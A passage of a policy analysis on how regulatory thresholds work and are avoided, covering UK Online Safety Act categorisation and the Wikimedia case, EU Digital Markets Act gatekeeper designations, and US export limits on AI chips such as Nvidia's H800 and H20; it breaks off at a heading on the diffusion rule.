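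Recommender systems and resharing seemed to matter most. A recommender system, which 44 of the services had, shows people content they did not look for. Resharing, which 31 had, lets users instantly pass content on within the service. Ofcom judged that a recommender alone was enough to spread content widely on a very large service, but that a smaller service needed both features.

The evidence for the user numbers is weaker. Ofcom found no research showing an audience size at which content begins to spread markedly faster. It chose about half of the UK population for one threshold and about a tenth for the other, and considered the result reasonable because it would cover roughly 12 to 16 services.

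Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, asked Ofcom for more detail. Its chief executive, Dawes (2024), replied with estimates for lower versions of the second threshold. Limits of 7, 6 and 5 million users would each have covered an estimated 16 services. The estimate rose to 18 at 4 million, 22 at 3 million and 25 at 2 million. The choice between 5 and 7 million therefore mattered little at the time, because no service with both features appeared to have a number of users in that range. This made 7 million a convenient threshold, since there were no borderline cases to argue about, but by July 2026 Meta's Threads had become one.

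Ofcom advised against expressing the thresholds as percentages, because a changing population would leave companies unsure whether they met them. The EU handles this by adjusting its figure only after the population changes by 5 percent. The UK thresholds are not indexed, so they stay the same until a minister takes new advice from Ofcom and amends the regulations.

### Ministers' outliers and campaigners' small sites

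Donelan worried that the rules would catch "the likes of Amazon" but not Pornhub, and would miss small, risky services. Officials answered that Category 1 was meant for services with a significant influence on public debate, and that other parts of the Act dealt with pornography and children. After the July 2024 election, a new minister, Baroness Jones, feared that the rules would cover Google Maps, Google Photos, Amazon and eBay.

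Officials had already looked for ways to exclude such outliers, including Wikipedia. They considered exempting charities or services without paid advertising, counting only people who use the recommender, and limiting the definition to recommenders "integral" to a service. They rejected all of these options because the changes might create loopholes and more research would cause delay. Ofcom believed it had no power to do that research until the first regulations were in force. Jones accepted the advice "reluctantly", writing that the Act left ministers little discretion.

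According to *Background briefing*, a note for a House of Lords debate, civil society groups ran a coordinated campaign to get the minister to disregard Ofcom's advice and put small but risky platforms in Category 1. This mattered because, as *Categorisation of services in the Online Safety Act* explains, the government had removed wider protections for adults from the bill, so Category 1's extra duties were the only remaining way to give them additional safeguards.

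Parliament had given ministers the power to do what the campaigners asked. The *Explanatory Memorandum* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) notes an amendment that let them set conditions based on features alone, with no minimum number of users. But Parliament had also changed what ministers must consider for Category 1, from the risk of harm to adults to how easily, quickly and widely content spreads. A forum of a few thousand people that encourages suicide ranks high on risk of harm but low on spread.

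Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, raised the issue of suicide forums before accepting Ofcom's thresholds in September 2024. In a statement to Parliament that December, Kyle (2024) acknowledged that critics thought risk was the more important factor, but replied that this was not the position in the Act as it now stood. He pointed to Ofcom's new taskforce for small but risky services, and to its power to fine any regulated service up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The UK Parliament's page on the regulations lists a "non-fatal" motion objecting to them, which records disapproval without blocking a measure. Both Houses approved the regulations.

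Category 1 status would probably have done little about the worst forums. A tool for filtering out suicide content is little use on a site whose members come for that content, and sites of any size must already tackle illegal content, including content that assists suicide. The campaigners' argument is stronger for small sites where only some of the material is harmful, because users who don't want to see it would benefit from the filters.

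### Wikipedia's ways out of Category 1

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, and a volunteer editor known in court as BLN sued the government in 2025. The judgment, *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Johnson, 2025), records that about 26 million people in the UK use Wikipedia each month. That is below the 34 million threshold but far above the 7 million one, so Wikipedia's status depended on whether it had both features.

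The regulations define a recommender as any system whose algorithm determines, "or otherwise affects", how users may encounter other users' content. Wikipedia's New Pages Feed might fit this definition. The feed, which most readers never see, lists new articles, predicts their quality and labels those that lack sources, so that volunteer moderators can check them. In its recommended definition, Ofcom also said that services typically use recommenders to encourage engagement with content. That sentence would have given Wikipedia an argument for a narrower reading, but the final regulations omit it.

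The foundation was most worried about the identity duty. Users have edited the article on Queen Elizabeth II more than 18,000 times, and 11 people contributed to its first sentence. If a reader chose to hide the work of unverified editors, many articles would stop making sense. BLN described threats against Wikipedia administrators and feared that a leak of verified identities would endanger editors.

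Phil Bradley-Schmieg, the foundation's lawyer, told the court that the foundation would probably have to consider steps to stay out of Category 1. One was to close the site to further UK visitors each month once it reached a limit of 7 million, about a quarter of its present UK audience. If new visitors arrived at an even pace, the site would reach that limit around the eighth day of the month. The foundation would also need a reliable way to recognize returning visitors, which is difficult because people can use the site without logging in.

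The other step was to remove features. This would have harmed readers less, but the New Pages Feed exists to catch bad articles, so removing it would have made the encyclopedia less reliable. Removing it might also not have been enough, because Ofcom had to consider Wikipedia's search function, its translation tool and a feature that suggests tasks to new editors as well.

Firms rarely describe in public how they could get under a threshold. The foundation did so to show how much the rules would harm it. That gave it a reason to emphasize drastic options, but the government did not challenge its evidence. The foundation carried out neither plan, so its evidence shows only how a service could avoid the threshold.

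### Why the challenge failed

The High Court dismissed the case on August 11, 2025. The foundation first argued that the minister had not properly considered how the two features affect the spread of content, because he ignored services where they play a minor part. Johnson held that the Act required only a general assessment across a vast number of services. The minister had also known that the rules might produce outliers, and had specifically considered online encyclopedias.

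The second argument was that the rules were irrational. Johnson agreed that it would be hard to defend a finding that Wikipedia's features make its content go viral, but the minister had made no such finding. He had chosen general criteria in a technical field, knowing that they were imperfect, and nobody had proposed a fully worked-out alternative. The foundation suggested considering time spent, because people in the UK spend about 18 minutes a month on Wikipedia and 32 hours on the sites of Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Johnson found no clear evidence that time spent is easy to measure for this purpose or that it predicts how far content spreads.

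The remaining arguments concerned human rights, including privacy, free expression and discrimination. To bring them, the foundation had to show that the rules affected it or were likely to. It had told Ofcom in May 2025 that Wikipedia was not in Category 1, then told the court in July that it probably was, without asking for a ruling. The government took no position. Johnson refused to decide the question, which both sides had avoided, and without an answer the foundation could not claim to be a victim.

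Johnson left Wikipedia several protections. Ofcom must interpret the regulations compatibly with human rights as far as possible. It could, for example, decide that moderators are not "users" when they moderate, so tools available only to them would not count. If Ofcom wrongly put Wikipedia in Category 1, the foundation could return to court. If the classification was correct but Wikipedia could not continue to operate, the minister might have to amend the regulations or exempt services like it. Johnson stressed that the judgment was not "a green light" for rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia.

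The foundation decided not to appeal, according to PPC Land's *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 status but stays on Ofcom watch list* (2026).

### The register

Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, published on July 10, 2026, puts 11 services in Category 1: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Quora, Reddit, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok, WhatsApp, X and YouTube. Category 2A consists of Google Search, Bing, ChatGPT's search function and Feed Deep Dive, an AI search assistant on Facebook. Ofcom says it has not found that the duties cover the whole of ChatGPT. The 24 services in Category 2B include Pornhub, Discord, Mumsnet, Strava and Uber Eats.

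Wikipedia is not in any category. Bradley-Schmieg (2026), in *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*, attributes this to "a novel reading of the law" by Ofcom but does not explain that reading. Wikipedia has far more than 7 million users, so Ofcom must have concluded that the site lacks at least one of the two features, or that the people who use them do not count toward the threshold.

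Wikipedia is, however, on a separate list of "emerging" Category 1 services, along with Threads, iMessage and Messenger. Services on this list have reached at least 75 percent of a Category 1 user threshold but have no extra duties. Wikipedia has an estimated 26 million users, only about 2 percent above the 25.5 million at which it qualifies for the list. The Wikimedia Foundation still wants a permanent exemption.

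A company can ask Ofcom to remove its service from the register if the service has changed in a relevant way. A social network could therefore leave Category 1 by dropping its recommender or its share button. That would serve the law's purpose because content would spread less easily, whereas removing Wikipedia's moderation tools would not.

Some duties, such as those on privacy and free expression, began when Ofcom published the register. The most demanding ones will start only once codes of practice are in place. Ofcom's consultations on the codes closed on October 2, 2026, and it has committed to final versions by mid-2027, according to *OSA categorisation*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May. As of December 2026, the thresholds are still those of February 2025, with no sign of an amendment.

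### Are the features worth the trouble?

The features narrowed Category 1 considerably. Ofcom's 2023 data show 29 services that reached more than a fifth of internet users aged 15 or over (about 10 million people). A threshold of 7 million users alone would have covered at least those 29. Adding the features cut the estimate to about 16 services, and the register has 11. iMessage and Messenger, which mostly carry private conversations, have more than 25 million users each but are outside Category 1.

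Combining user numbers with features delayed the register. Ofcom first expected to publish it by the end of 2024. The change of government and ministers' second thoughts moved that to summer 2025, and the Wikimedia case, which was mainly about how to define the features, contributed to a further delay of about a year. Under the Digital Services Act, which uses user numbers alone, the European Commission made its first designations two months after companies published their figures. Zalando and Amazon also sued over the user count, but the Commission had already designated them.

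The decisions are also harder to check, because the register does not list user numbers or the features Ofcom found. Two of the services that worried Jones, Amazon and Google Maps, are not on it. Ofcom refused a request to explain why, saying that searching staff emails would take more than 18 hours (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Amazon lacks a required feature or Ofcom counted only some of its visitors.

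Johnson accepted that rigid criteria usually suit systems that make very large numbers of decisions, such as welfare benefits, and that fewer than 20 services were likely to fall into Category 1. Parliament could have let Ofcom choose them individually. EU lawmakers rejected case-by-case judgments partly because they would be slow, but under the British criteria Ofcom still had to examine services one at a time, send them provisional decisions in March 2026 and consider their replies. It also had no discretion to leave out a service that met the criteria but posed little risk.

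## The EU Digital Markets Act: turnover, market value and users

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the European Union's competition law for the biggest online platforms. Like the Digital Services Act, it has a threshold of 45 million monthly users, but it also takes into account the company's financial size and the number of businesses that use the service. The European Commission designates companies under the DMA as "gatekeepers", because other firms have to go through them to reach customers. Gatekeepers must get consent before combining personal data from different services, and they must let people delete preinstalled apps. They may not rank their own products above those of rivals. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

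### Three requirements and their numbers

The DMA covers ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, social networks, marketplaces and app stores, operating systems, browsers, messaging apps and cloud computing. A company that provides one of these is a gatekeeper if it satisfies three general requirements. Each requirement has numerical thresholds, and a company that reaches them faces a rebuttable presumption that it satisfies the requirement.

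| Requirement | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
| Its service is an important gateway between businesses and consumers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
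| Its position is entrenched and durable | Both user figures reached in each of the last three financial years |

The first test applies to the company, and the other two apply to each service. Booking Holdings, for example, is a gatekeeper only for Booking.com, while Google's parent Alphabet is a gatekeeper for eight services.

A company that reaches all the figures has two months to notify the European Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The duties apply six months after designation. According to a Commission staff paper, the figures let companies work out for themselves whether they must notify.

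### From €6.5 billion to €7.5 billion

The Commission's proposal of December 2020 set the financial thresholds at €6.5 billion of turnover or €65 billion of market value, and the member states kept those figures. Andreas Schwab, the German conservative who was the European Parliament's lead negotiator, first suggested €10 billion and €100 billion, but Parliament settled on €8 billion and €80 billion. Parliament and the member states agreed on €7.5 billion and €75 billion in March 2022. The market value threshold was ten times the turnover threshold in every version, so the negotiators were in effect bargaining over a single number, much as California's legislators did when they halved two thresholds at once.

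The user thresholds did not change. According to the DMA's preamble, they should represent a "substantive percentage" of the EU's population and of the businesses that use online platforms. The threshold of 45 million users is a tenth of the population. The case for 10,000 business users is weaker, because the Commission estimated in 2018 that more than a million EU businesses traded through platforms, and 10,000 is less than 1 percent of that.

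Some gatekeepers and their trade associations told the Commission during its 2026 review that the figures may be arbitrary and aimed at companies from "certain geographies", meaning the United States. Some evidence supports this. In 2021 Schwab told the Financial Times that the law should focus on the five biggest American companies, perhaps with China's Alibaba as a sixth, and should not add a European firm just to please President Biden. Six of the seven gatekeepers have American parent companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking Holdings, Meta and Microsoft), and the seventh, ByteDance, is Chinese.

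The Commission replied that the figures capture the true gateways and that a company caught by mistake can rebut the presumption. That defends the result but does not address whether lawmakers had particular companies in mind. The bargaining over the threshold is poor evidence that they did. The five American giants were each worth far more than €100 billion and would have met the threshold in every version, so raising it could only exempt smaller firms.

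The list of services does more to determine which companies the law covers. Music streaming is not on it, so the Swedish company Spotify is outside the law, although it had enough users and a high enough market value by 2025. But video streaming is not on the list either, which leaves out the American company Netflix. Samsung, which is neither American nor Chinese, met the thresholds with its web browser but avoided designation by rebuttal, according to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 5 September 2023* (2023).

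### Five app stores and three browsers

Under the DMA's anti-avoidance rule, a company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services in order to get below the thresholds. If it does, the Commission can designate it anyway. Like the evasion ban in the American bulk data rule, this clause depends on the company's purpose.

Under the DMA's annex, services of the same kind count separately only if consumers or businesses use them for different purposes. Separate web addresses or national versions are not enough. This rule applies without proof that a company intended to avoid the thresholds.

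Apple tested this rule in July 2023, when it notified the Commission of its user numbers. Wolters Kluwer's *Apple Seeks to Challenge its Designation Under the DMA* sets out the division it proposed:

- The App Store was five stores, for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple TV.
- The Safari browser was three browsers, for the iPhone, iPad and Mac.
- The software that runs those five devices was five operating systems.

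If Apple's app stores had been counted separately, only the iPhone store would have passed 45 million users, and Apple could have run the other four without the DMA's duties. In figures it published in early 2023 for the Digital Services Act, Apple put the EU audience of the iPhone store at about 101 million, the iPad store at 23 million and the Mac store at 6 million.

In *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023), the decision that designated Apple as a gatekeeper, the European Commission refused to treat versions of the App Store or Safari on different devices as separate services. It reasoned that people use each product for the same purpose on every device. Consumers use the App Store to find and install apps, and developers use it to distribute them, whether the device is a phone or a television. People use Safari to visit websites on every device it runs on. Apple's website did not help its case,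 since it advertised the browser with the words "Same Safari. Different device."

Apple tried to have one service counted as several, but it did so openly in its filing and did not change any product to support the claim. The separate versions were also older than the law. Apple gave the iPad's operating system its own name, iPadOS, in 2019, more than a year before the Commission proposed the DMA. The Commission would therefore have had difficulty showing that Apple had split its services to escape the thresholds, but it didn't need to, because the counting rule was enough.

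Apple challenged the App Store decision in court, arguing that the Commission had misread the law and got facts wrong when it treated the five stores as one. The challenge could at most free the four smaller stores, since Apple had itself notified the iPhone store as meeting the thresholds. Apple also challenged the DMA's requirement that it let other companies' products work with the iPhone's operating system. On July 8, the General Court (2026) held that part of the case inadmissible because the decision to designate Apple did not itself apply the requirement.

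### iPadOS: over one threshold and under another

The Commission agreed with Apple that iPadOS was a separate operating system from the iPhone's iOS. On its own, iPadOS had fewer than 45 million monthly users.

The Commission then used qualitative designation, its power to designate a service that falls below the numerical thresholds. It has to investigate the market and show that the company still meets the three general requirements. It considers factors including the company's size, its number of users, network effects (a service becoming more useful as more people join), how hard it is to switch to a rival, and the company's position in related markets.

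The Commission opened its investigation of iPadOS in September 2023, on the same day it designated Apple's other services, and designated iPadOS on April 29, 2024. The iPad had eleven times the required number of business users, or at least 110,000, and its consumer numbers were close to 45 million and likely to rise. The Commission also found that Apple's wider range of products locked consumers in, and that developers could not realistically ignore the iPad's customers, particularly for games.

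Apple's argument about operating systems therefore succeeded, but it kept the iPad outside the law for less than eight months. Qualitative designation is a useful backup to an anti-splitting rule because the regulator does not need to prove why a service is separate or why it is small. But it is slower than applying a numerical threshold and easier to dispute. The iPad was also an unusually easy case because it was just below one threshold and far above the other.

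### ByteDance's failed rebuttal

A company that meets the thresholds can argue that, exceptionally, its service is not a gateway. The Commission can reject its arguments without a full investigation if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption.

In 2023 ByteDance, which owns the video app TikTok, argued that it should not be designated a gatekeeper even though it met the thresholds. Its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, so it met the financial threshold only through its market value. ByteDance said this value came mostly from its business in China, where TikTok is not available, and so was weak evidence of its impact on Europe. It also said that TikTok's users use rival apps and that, unlike Meta or Google, it had no group of connected services to keep them from leaving. It described TikTok as a challenger to established companies, which had already copied its short videos.

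The Commission rejected ByteDance's arguments and designated TikTok, and the General Court upheld the decision on July 17, 2024. The judges held that a high worldwide market value, combined with a large number of European users, shows a company's financial strength and its potential to make money from those users. They found that ByteDance had not given enough evidence for its claims about user loyalty. TikTok had also grown to about half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU within a few years, and it had strengthened its position even after Meta and YouTube launched competing products.

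ByteDance's first argument is a valid criticism of the metric, because two companies with identical European businesses can get different results if one also has a large business in Asia. The court's answer is partly reasonable, since money earned in China can pay for expansion in Europe. But that concerns what a company could do in Europe, while turnover measures what it already does there. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, and the case was still pending in April 2026.

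### iMessage and Bing

By April 2026 the Commission had received 15 rebuttals, and 12 had succeeded, unlike ByteDance's. The Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and opened market investigations into the other five. Those five concerned Apple's iMessage, the social network X, and Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service, and the Commission designated none of them.

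In some cases, the counting rules explain a high success rate better than leniency by the Commission does. For a search engine, a "business user" is any firm whose website appears in the index. Search engines that cover the whole web have millions of business users without doing business with any, so the threshold of 10,000 excludes none of them. For a messaging app, a business counts if it took part in a single conversation with a consumer during the year, as when a plumber confirms an appointment through iMessage. In practice, only the threshold of 45 million consumers matters in both categories.

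Bing had well over 45 million users in the EU, but it handled only a few percent of searches, while Google handled more than 90 percent. Few businesses would see Bing as a gateway they had to use. Apple likewise told the Commission that iMessage met all the thresholds but was not an important way for businesses to reach consumers. The Commission closed both investigations in February 2024, about five months after opening them.

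These cases differ from TikTok's mainly in relative size. TikTok was smaller than its largest rivals but comparable to them, while Bing was much smaller than its largest rivals. The thresholds count a service's users but not its competitors'. That makes them easy to apply, but a service with 100 million users can be dominant in one market and marginal in another.

Other rebuttals were based on how a service works. The Commission accepted that Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook.com are not gateways because email runs on open standards, so a business can reach a Gmail user from any other provider. In early 2026 it also decided not to designate Apple Maps and Apple's advertising service, although Apple had notified it in November 2025 that both met the thresholds.

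Gatekeepers and their allies complain that the process is opaque and the standard of proof is inconsistent. The Commission cites the ByteDance judgment, which approved its approach to the burden of proof.

### Meta gets Marketplace below 10,000

Facebook Marketplace was the first service to lose its designation under the DMA. The European Commission designated it in September 2023. On March 5, 2024, two days before the DMA's duties began to apply, Meta asked the Commission to remove the designation. The Commission agreed on April 23, 2025. According to its annual report on 2025, the service no longer met the quantitative thresholds.

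Marketplace had lost business users partly because of Meta's own actions. When the Commission announced the decision, it explained that Meta had taken extra enforcement and monitoring measures against businesses selling to consumers on Marketplace, and that the number of business users had fallen below 10,000 in 2024.

Meta removed businesses from Marketplace, the number of business users fell below the threshold, and its DMA duties for the service ended. The public record does not establish that escaping the DMA was Meta's only motive, since Meta had always presented Marketplace as a place for private sales. The outcome is defensible under the law's aims, because the DMA protects businesses that depend on a platform, and a site that excludes them has few to protect. But the businesses Meta removed lost a sales channel, and a law meant to help businesses reach customers gave Meta a reason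 to remove them.

### Cloud services below the numbers

Cloud computing (renting computing power and storage over the internet) has been on the DMA's list from the start. In 2023 none of the large providers notified the Commission, and all said they were below the thresholds.

The counting rule makes the thresholds very hard for cloud services to reach. A service's end users are those who use it in return for some kind of payment. Someone who watches a film on a streaming site that runs on Amazon's servers is the site's customer and does not count as a user of Amazon's cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS) could therefore support apps used by most Europeans and still have far fewer than 45 million end users. Respondents to the Commission's consultation blamed these definitions and asked the Commission to designate cloud services on qualitative grounds.

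In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into AWS and Microsoft Azure. By June 2026 it had reached the preliminary view that both were gateways despite not meeting the numerical thresholds (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It found that they were the two largest cloud services in the EU, with entrenched customers, high switching costs and investment that seemed to have significantly outpaced that of competitors. It also found that their AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor for customers choosing a cloud provider, and that much of the new demand created by AI appeared to stay with the two companies.

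The Commission confirmed the designations on December 8, 2026, according to El Folio's *La UE pone bajo vigilancia la nube de Amazon y Microsoft* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply. Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud.

Microsoft's complaint illustrates a drawback of judging cases individually. El Folio gives worldwide market shares for early 2026 of 28 percent for AWS, 21 percent for Azure and 14 percent for Google. European shares may differ, and market share is only one of the factors, but with a numerical threshold, Google, Microsoft and their customers would have known in advance why the line fell between second and third place. The investigations also took nearly 13 months, whereas the Commission has 45 working days when a company meets the Act's numerical thresholds.

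A third investigation, due to finish by May 2027, is examining whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services. Lawmakers wrote many of those duties with app stores and search engines in mind. The final report may include proposed changes.

### The 2026 review

The DMA required the European Commission to review the law by May 2026. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published on April 28, concluded that the DMA "remains fit for purpose" and needs no revision, so the 2022 thresholds are unchanged.

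Some respondents wanted a period shorter than three years, which they considered too slow for fast-growing services such as AI platforms. Others worried about companies that dominate one region or a niche market without reaching 45 million people across the EU, the same gap that Amazon identified in the Digital Services Act. The Commission replied to all of them that it can add a service that falls short of the figures and release one that exceeds them. Two services below the figures were under investigation at the time, which supports this answer. But each correction takes months, and in three years the Commission had added a service this way only once, for iPadOS.

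Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, describes the review's result as a choice to enforce the existing law instead of expanding its scope. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, called the review a missed opportunity on cloud services, AI and social media.

Only a new law can change the DMA's figures. They are not indexed, and the 45 million threshold does not adjust with population as it does under the Digital Services Act. The Commission can, however, change the counting rules by delegated act, so it could have redefined who counts as a user of a cloud service without a new law. That change would have applied to every provider, including Google, and would have answered Microsoft's objection in advance.

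### AI assistants and the three-year rule

AI services and the cloud were the two most prominent subjects in the consultation. Many respondents thought the DMA already covered the main problems and wanted firmer enforcement. Many others wanted a new category for AI models and chatbots, or a definition of search engines that expressly included them. A smaller group, including gatekeepers, argued that the market was competitive and too young to regulate.

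The DMA already applies when a gatekeeper builds AI into a designated service, as Google has done with the AI summaries in its search results. For separate products, the Commission will assess whether some AI services are "virtual assistants". That category has been on the DMA's list since 2022 but is empty, because no company has notified a virtual assistant that meets the thresholds. The Commission is also considering a market investigation into whether AI services need their own category.

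The thresholds would apply slowly to ChatGPT. OpenAI added web search to it in late October 2024, and the company is worth several times the €75 billion threshold. If the Commission treated that function as a search engine, as it has under the Digital Services Act, the first full financial year above 45 million users would be 2025. The presumption of a durable position requires three such years, so it could not arise before the end of 2027. After notification, designation and the compliance period, the duties would begin in late 2028, about four years after the launch.

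The three-year rule is meant to exclude services that are popular only briefly. Threads lost most of its early users within weeks, which is a good argument for the rule. If a service keeps growing, the Commission can act sooner by designating a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but will foreseeably gain one, and imposing a limited set of the DMA's duties on it. The Commission had not used this power by April 2026.

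In the meantime, counting as a search engine could help an AI company. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must share anonymized search data with competing search engines, and AI chatbots that offer search may also be entitled to it.

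## US export controls on AI chips: performance limits and chips built to meet them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports, sets limits on AI chip exports based on how fast a chip calculates. Manufacturers decide that speed when they design the chip, whereas companies have only indirect control over the user numbers that platform laws count. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, has repeatedly built products for China to fall just inside the limits, and has stated publicly that they comply.

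### A test built around one chip

In August 2022 the US government sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to sell its A100 chip, or the faster H100 that was about to replace it, to China. The requirement, which Nvidia described in a stock market filing, also covered any future Nvidia chip whose processing speed and chip-to-chip data rate both reached levels "roughly equivalent to the A100".

BIS turned this into a general rule on October 7. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the stated reasons are China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions, and BIS would presumptively deny most applications:

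- Its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles, was 4,800 or more. BIS now calls this product total processing performance (TPP).
- It could exchange data with other chips, not counting memory chips, at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits that store each number. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying operations per second by bit length puts arithmetic at different bit lengths on one scale. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both 312 × 16 and 624 × 8 equal 4,992.

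The second condition matters because developers train a large model on hundreds or thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange partial results. The A100 has 12 links of 50 GB/s, or 600 GB/s in total, which met the second condition exactly. It exceeded the first limit by 4 percent. The EU derived its threshold of 45 million users from a share of its population, whereas the US government fitted these limits to a chip whose export it had already decided to stop.

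Under the counting rule, BIS used the highest speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, but ignored the higher speeds that chips reach on data consisting mostly of zeros. It also counted the performance a chip was "programmable to have", so a manufacturer could not comply by using a software setting that the customer could reverse.

### The A800 and H800

A month after the rule, Reuters reported that Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a new chip, the A800. It had the A100's processing speed, but its links ran at 400 GB/s instead of 600. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed it, a statement that closely follows the wording of the counting rule.

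In March 2023 Nvidia confirmed that it had made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. The H100 is more than three times as fast as the A100, with a TPP of 15,832 and links of 900 GB/s. The H800 has the same TPP, but its links run at 400 GB/s. Its total was 528 GB/s even with the 128 GB/s connection to the rest of the server included.

Nvidia could legally sell China a chip with more than three times the threshold for processing performance without a licence, because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions. It kept the chip under the limit that affected its customers less. The UK's Category 1 test has the same weakness where it requires two features together.

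This case meets the standard for documented avoidance unusually clearly. The specifications were public, the old and new products differed mainly in the feature the rule limited, and the company gave the rule as its reason for the change.

### Why BIS dropped the link test

BIS announced a revision in October 2023 after learning that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) confirms that the new test removed the link rate. One of BIS's replies to public comments in the 2023 BIS document still describes the link rate as retained, but the new limits do not include it.

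Without the link test, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was enough to require a licence, so the A800 and H800 now needed one. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, each under 4,800, BIS also added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres.

An A100 has 826 mm² of silicon. If a designer cut it in half, each half would have 413 mm² and a TPP of 2,496, below the 4,800 threshold, and the two together would do an A100's work. But each half would have the same density as the whole chip, 6.0, which is above the new limit of 5.92.

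The revision created two levels of control for data-centre chips going to China:

- A chip needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.
- A seller could export a weaker chip after notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for objections. This level covered a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

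The rule exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres. It was due to take effect on November 17, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to its main data-centre chips.

### The H20 and the edges of the new limits

In November 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published the specifications of three new Nvidia chips for China. Each fell just below a different limit for the notification level. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 (limit 2,400), the L20 had a density of about 3.1 (limit 3.2), and the L2 had a TPP of 1,544 (limit 1,600). That December Nvidia also released the RTX 4090 D for China, a slower version of its top gaming card. Its TPP was about 4,700, just under the 4,800 limit for chips not meant for data centres.

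The H20's design follows from the thresholds. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs at least 750 mm² of silicon to keep its density below 3.2. The H20 used the H100's 814 mm² design with most of its calculating power switched off, which gave it a density of 2.9. To go above 2,400 without notifying BIS, Nvidia would have needed a density below 1.6 and therefore more than 1,500 mm² of silicon, nearly twice the H100's area. The H20 was close to the fastest chip that the thresholds allowed without notification for a single piece of silicon of its size.

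The table uses Nvidia's published specifications for speed, links and memory. The last two columns show whether a sale to China needed a licence under the general limits of each rule.

| Chip | TPP | Link rate (GB/s) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence under 2022 rule | Licence under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes |
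| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2,039 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 had 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, but Nvidia could restore its links to 900 GB/s because BIS no longer counted link speed. Nvidia also gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it could read from its memory faster. Memory bandwidth often determines how fast a trained model can answer users, because the chip must reread the model's parameters for each piece of text it generates. SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 would be more than 20 percent faster than the H100 at answering users, despite being far slower at training.

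### What DeepSeek-V3 showed

In December 2024, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V3, a model whose performance was close to that of leading American models. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about 57 days, using 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

The report also describes how DeepSeek made communication between chips more efficient. V3 is divided into many specialized parts, and the company limited how many servers had to exchange data for each piece of text. Its engineers also wrote low-level code that reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (about 15 percent) for managing traffic. Some of this work would have been useful on H100s too, because in the A800 and H800 Nvidia had slowed only the direct links among chips inside a server,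 and data travels between servers over a separate network.

Many commentators took V3 as evidence that the controls had failed or had pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that it showed neither. The H800 had been legal under the first rule, so DeepSeek's possession of it was little evidence of whether a stricter rule would work. He also thought V3's cost was roughly in line with the steady fall in training costs across the industry. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and favours strict controls, but DeepSeek's own founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

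In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official's claim did not establish which chips DeepSeek used to train V3, so it does not refute the technical report.

If the report is accurate, it is strong evidence against the link limit, which required extra engineering from DeepSeek and perhaps slowed the training run but did not prevent it. It is much weaker evidence against limiting processing performance. Matching the processing performance of 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s, the electricity to run them, and the harder work of coordinating more than six times as many chips.

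### The diffusion rule

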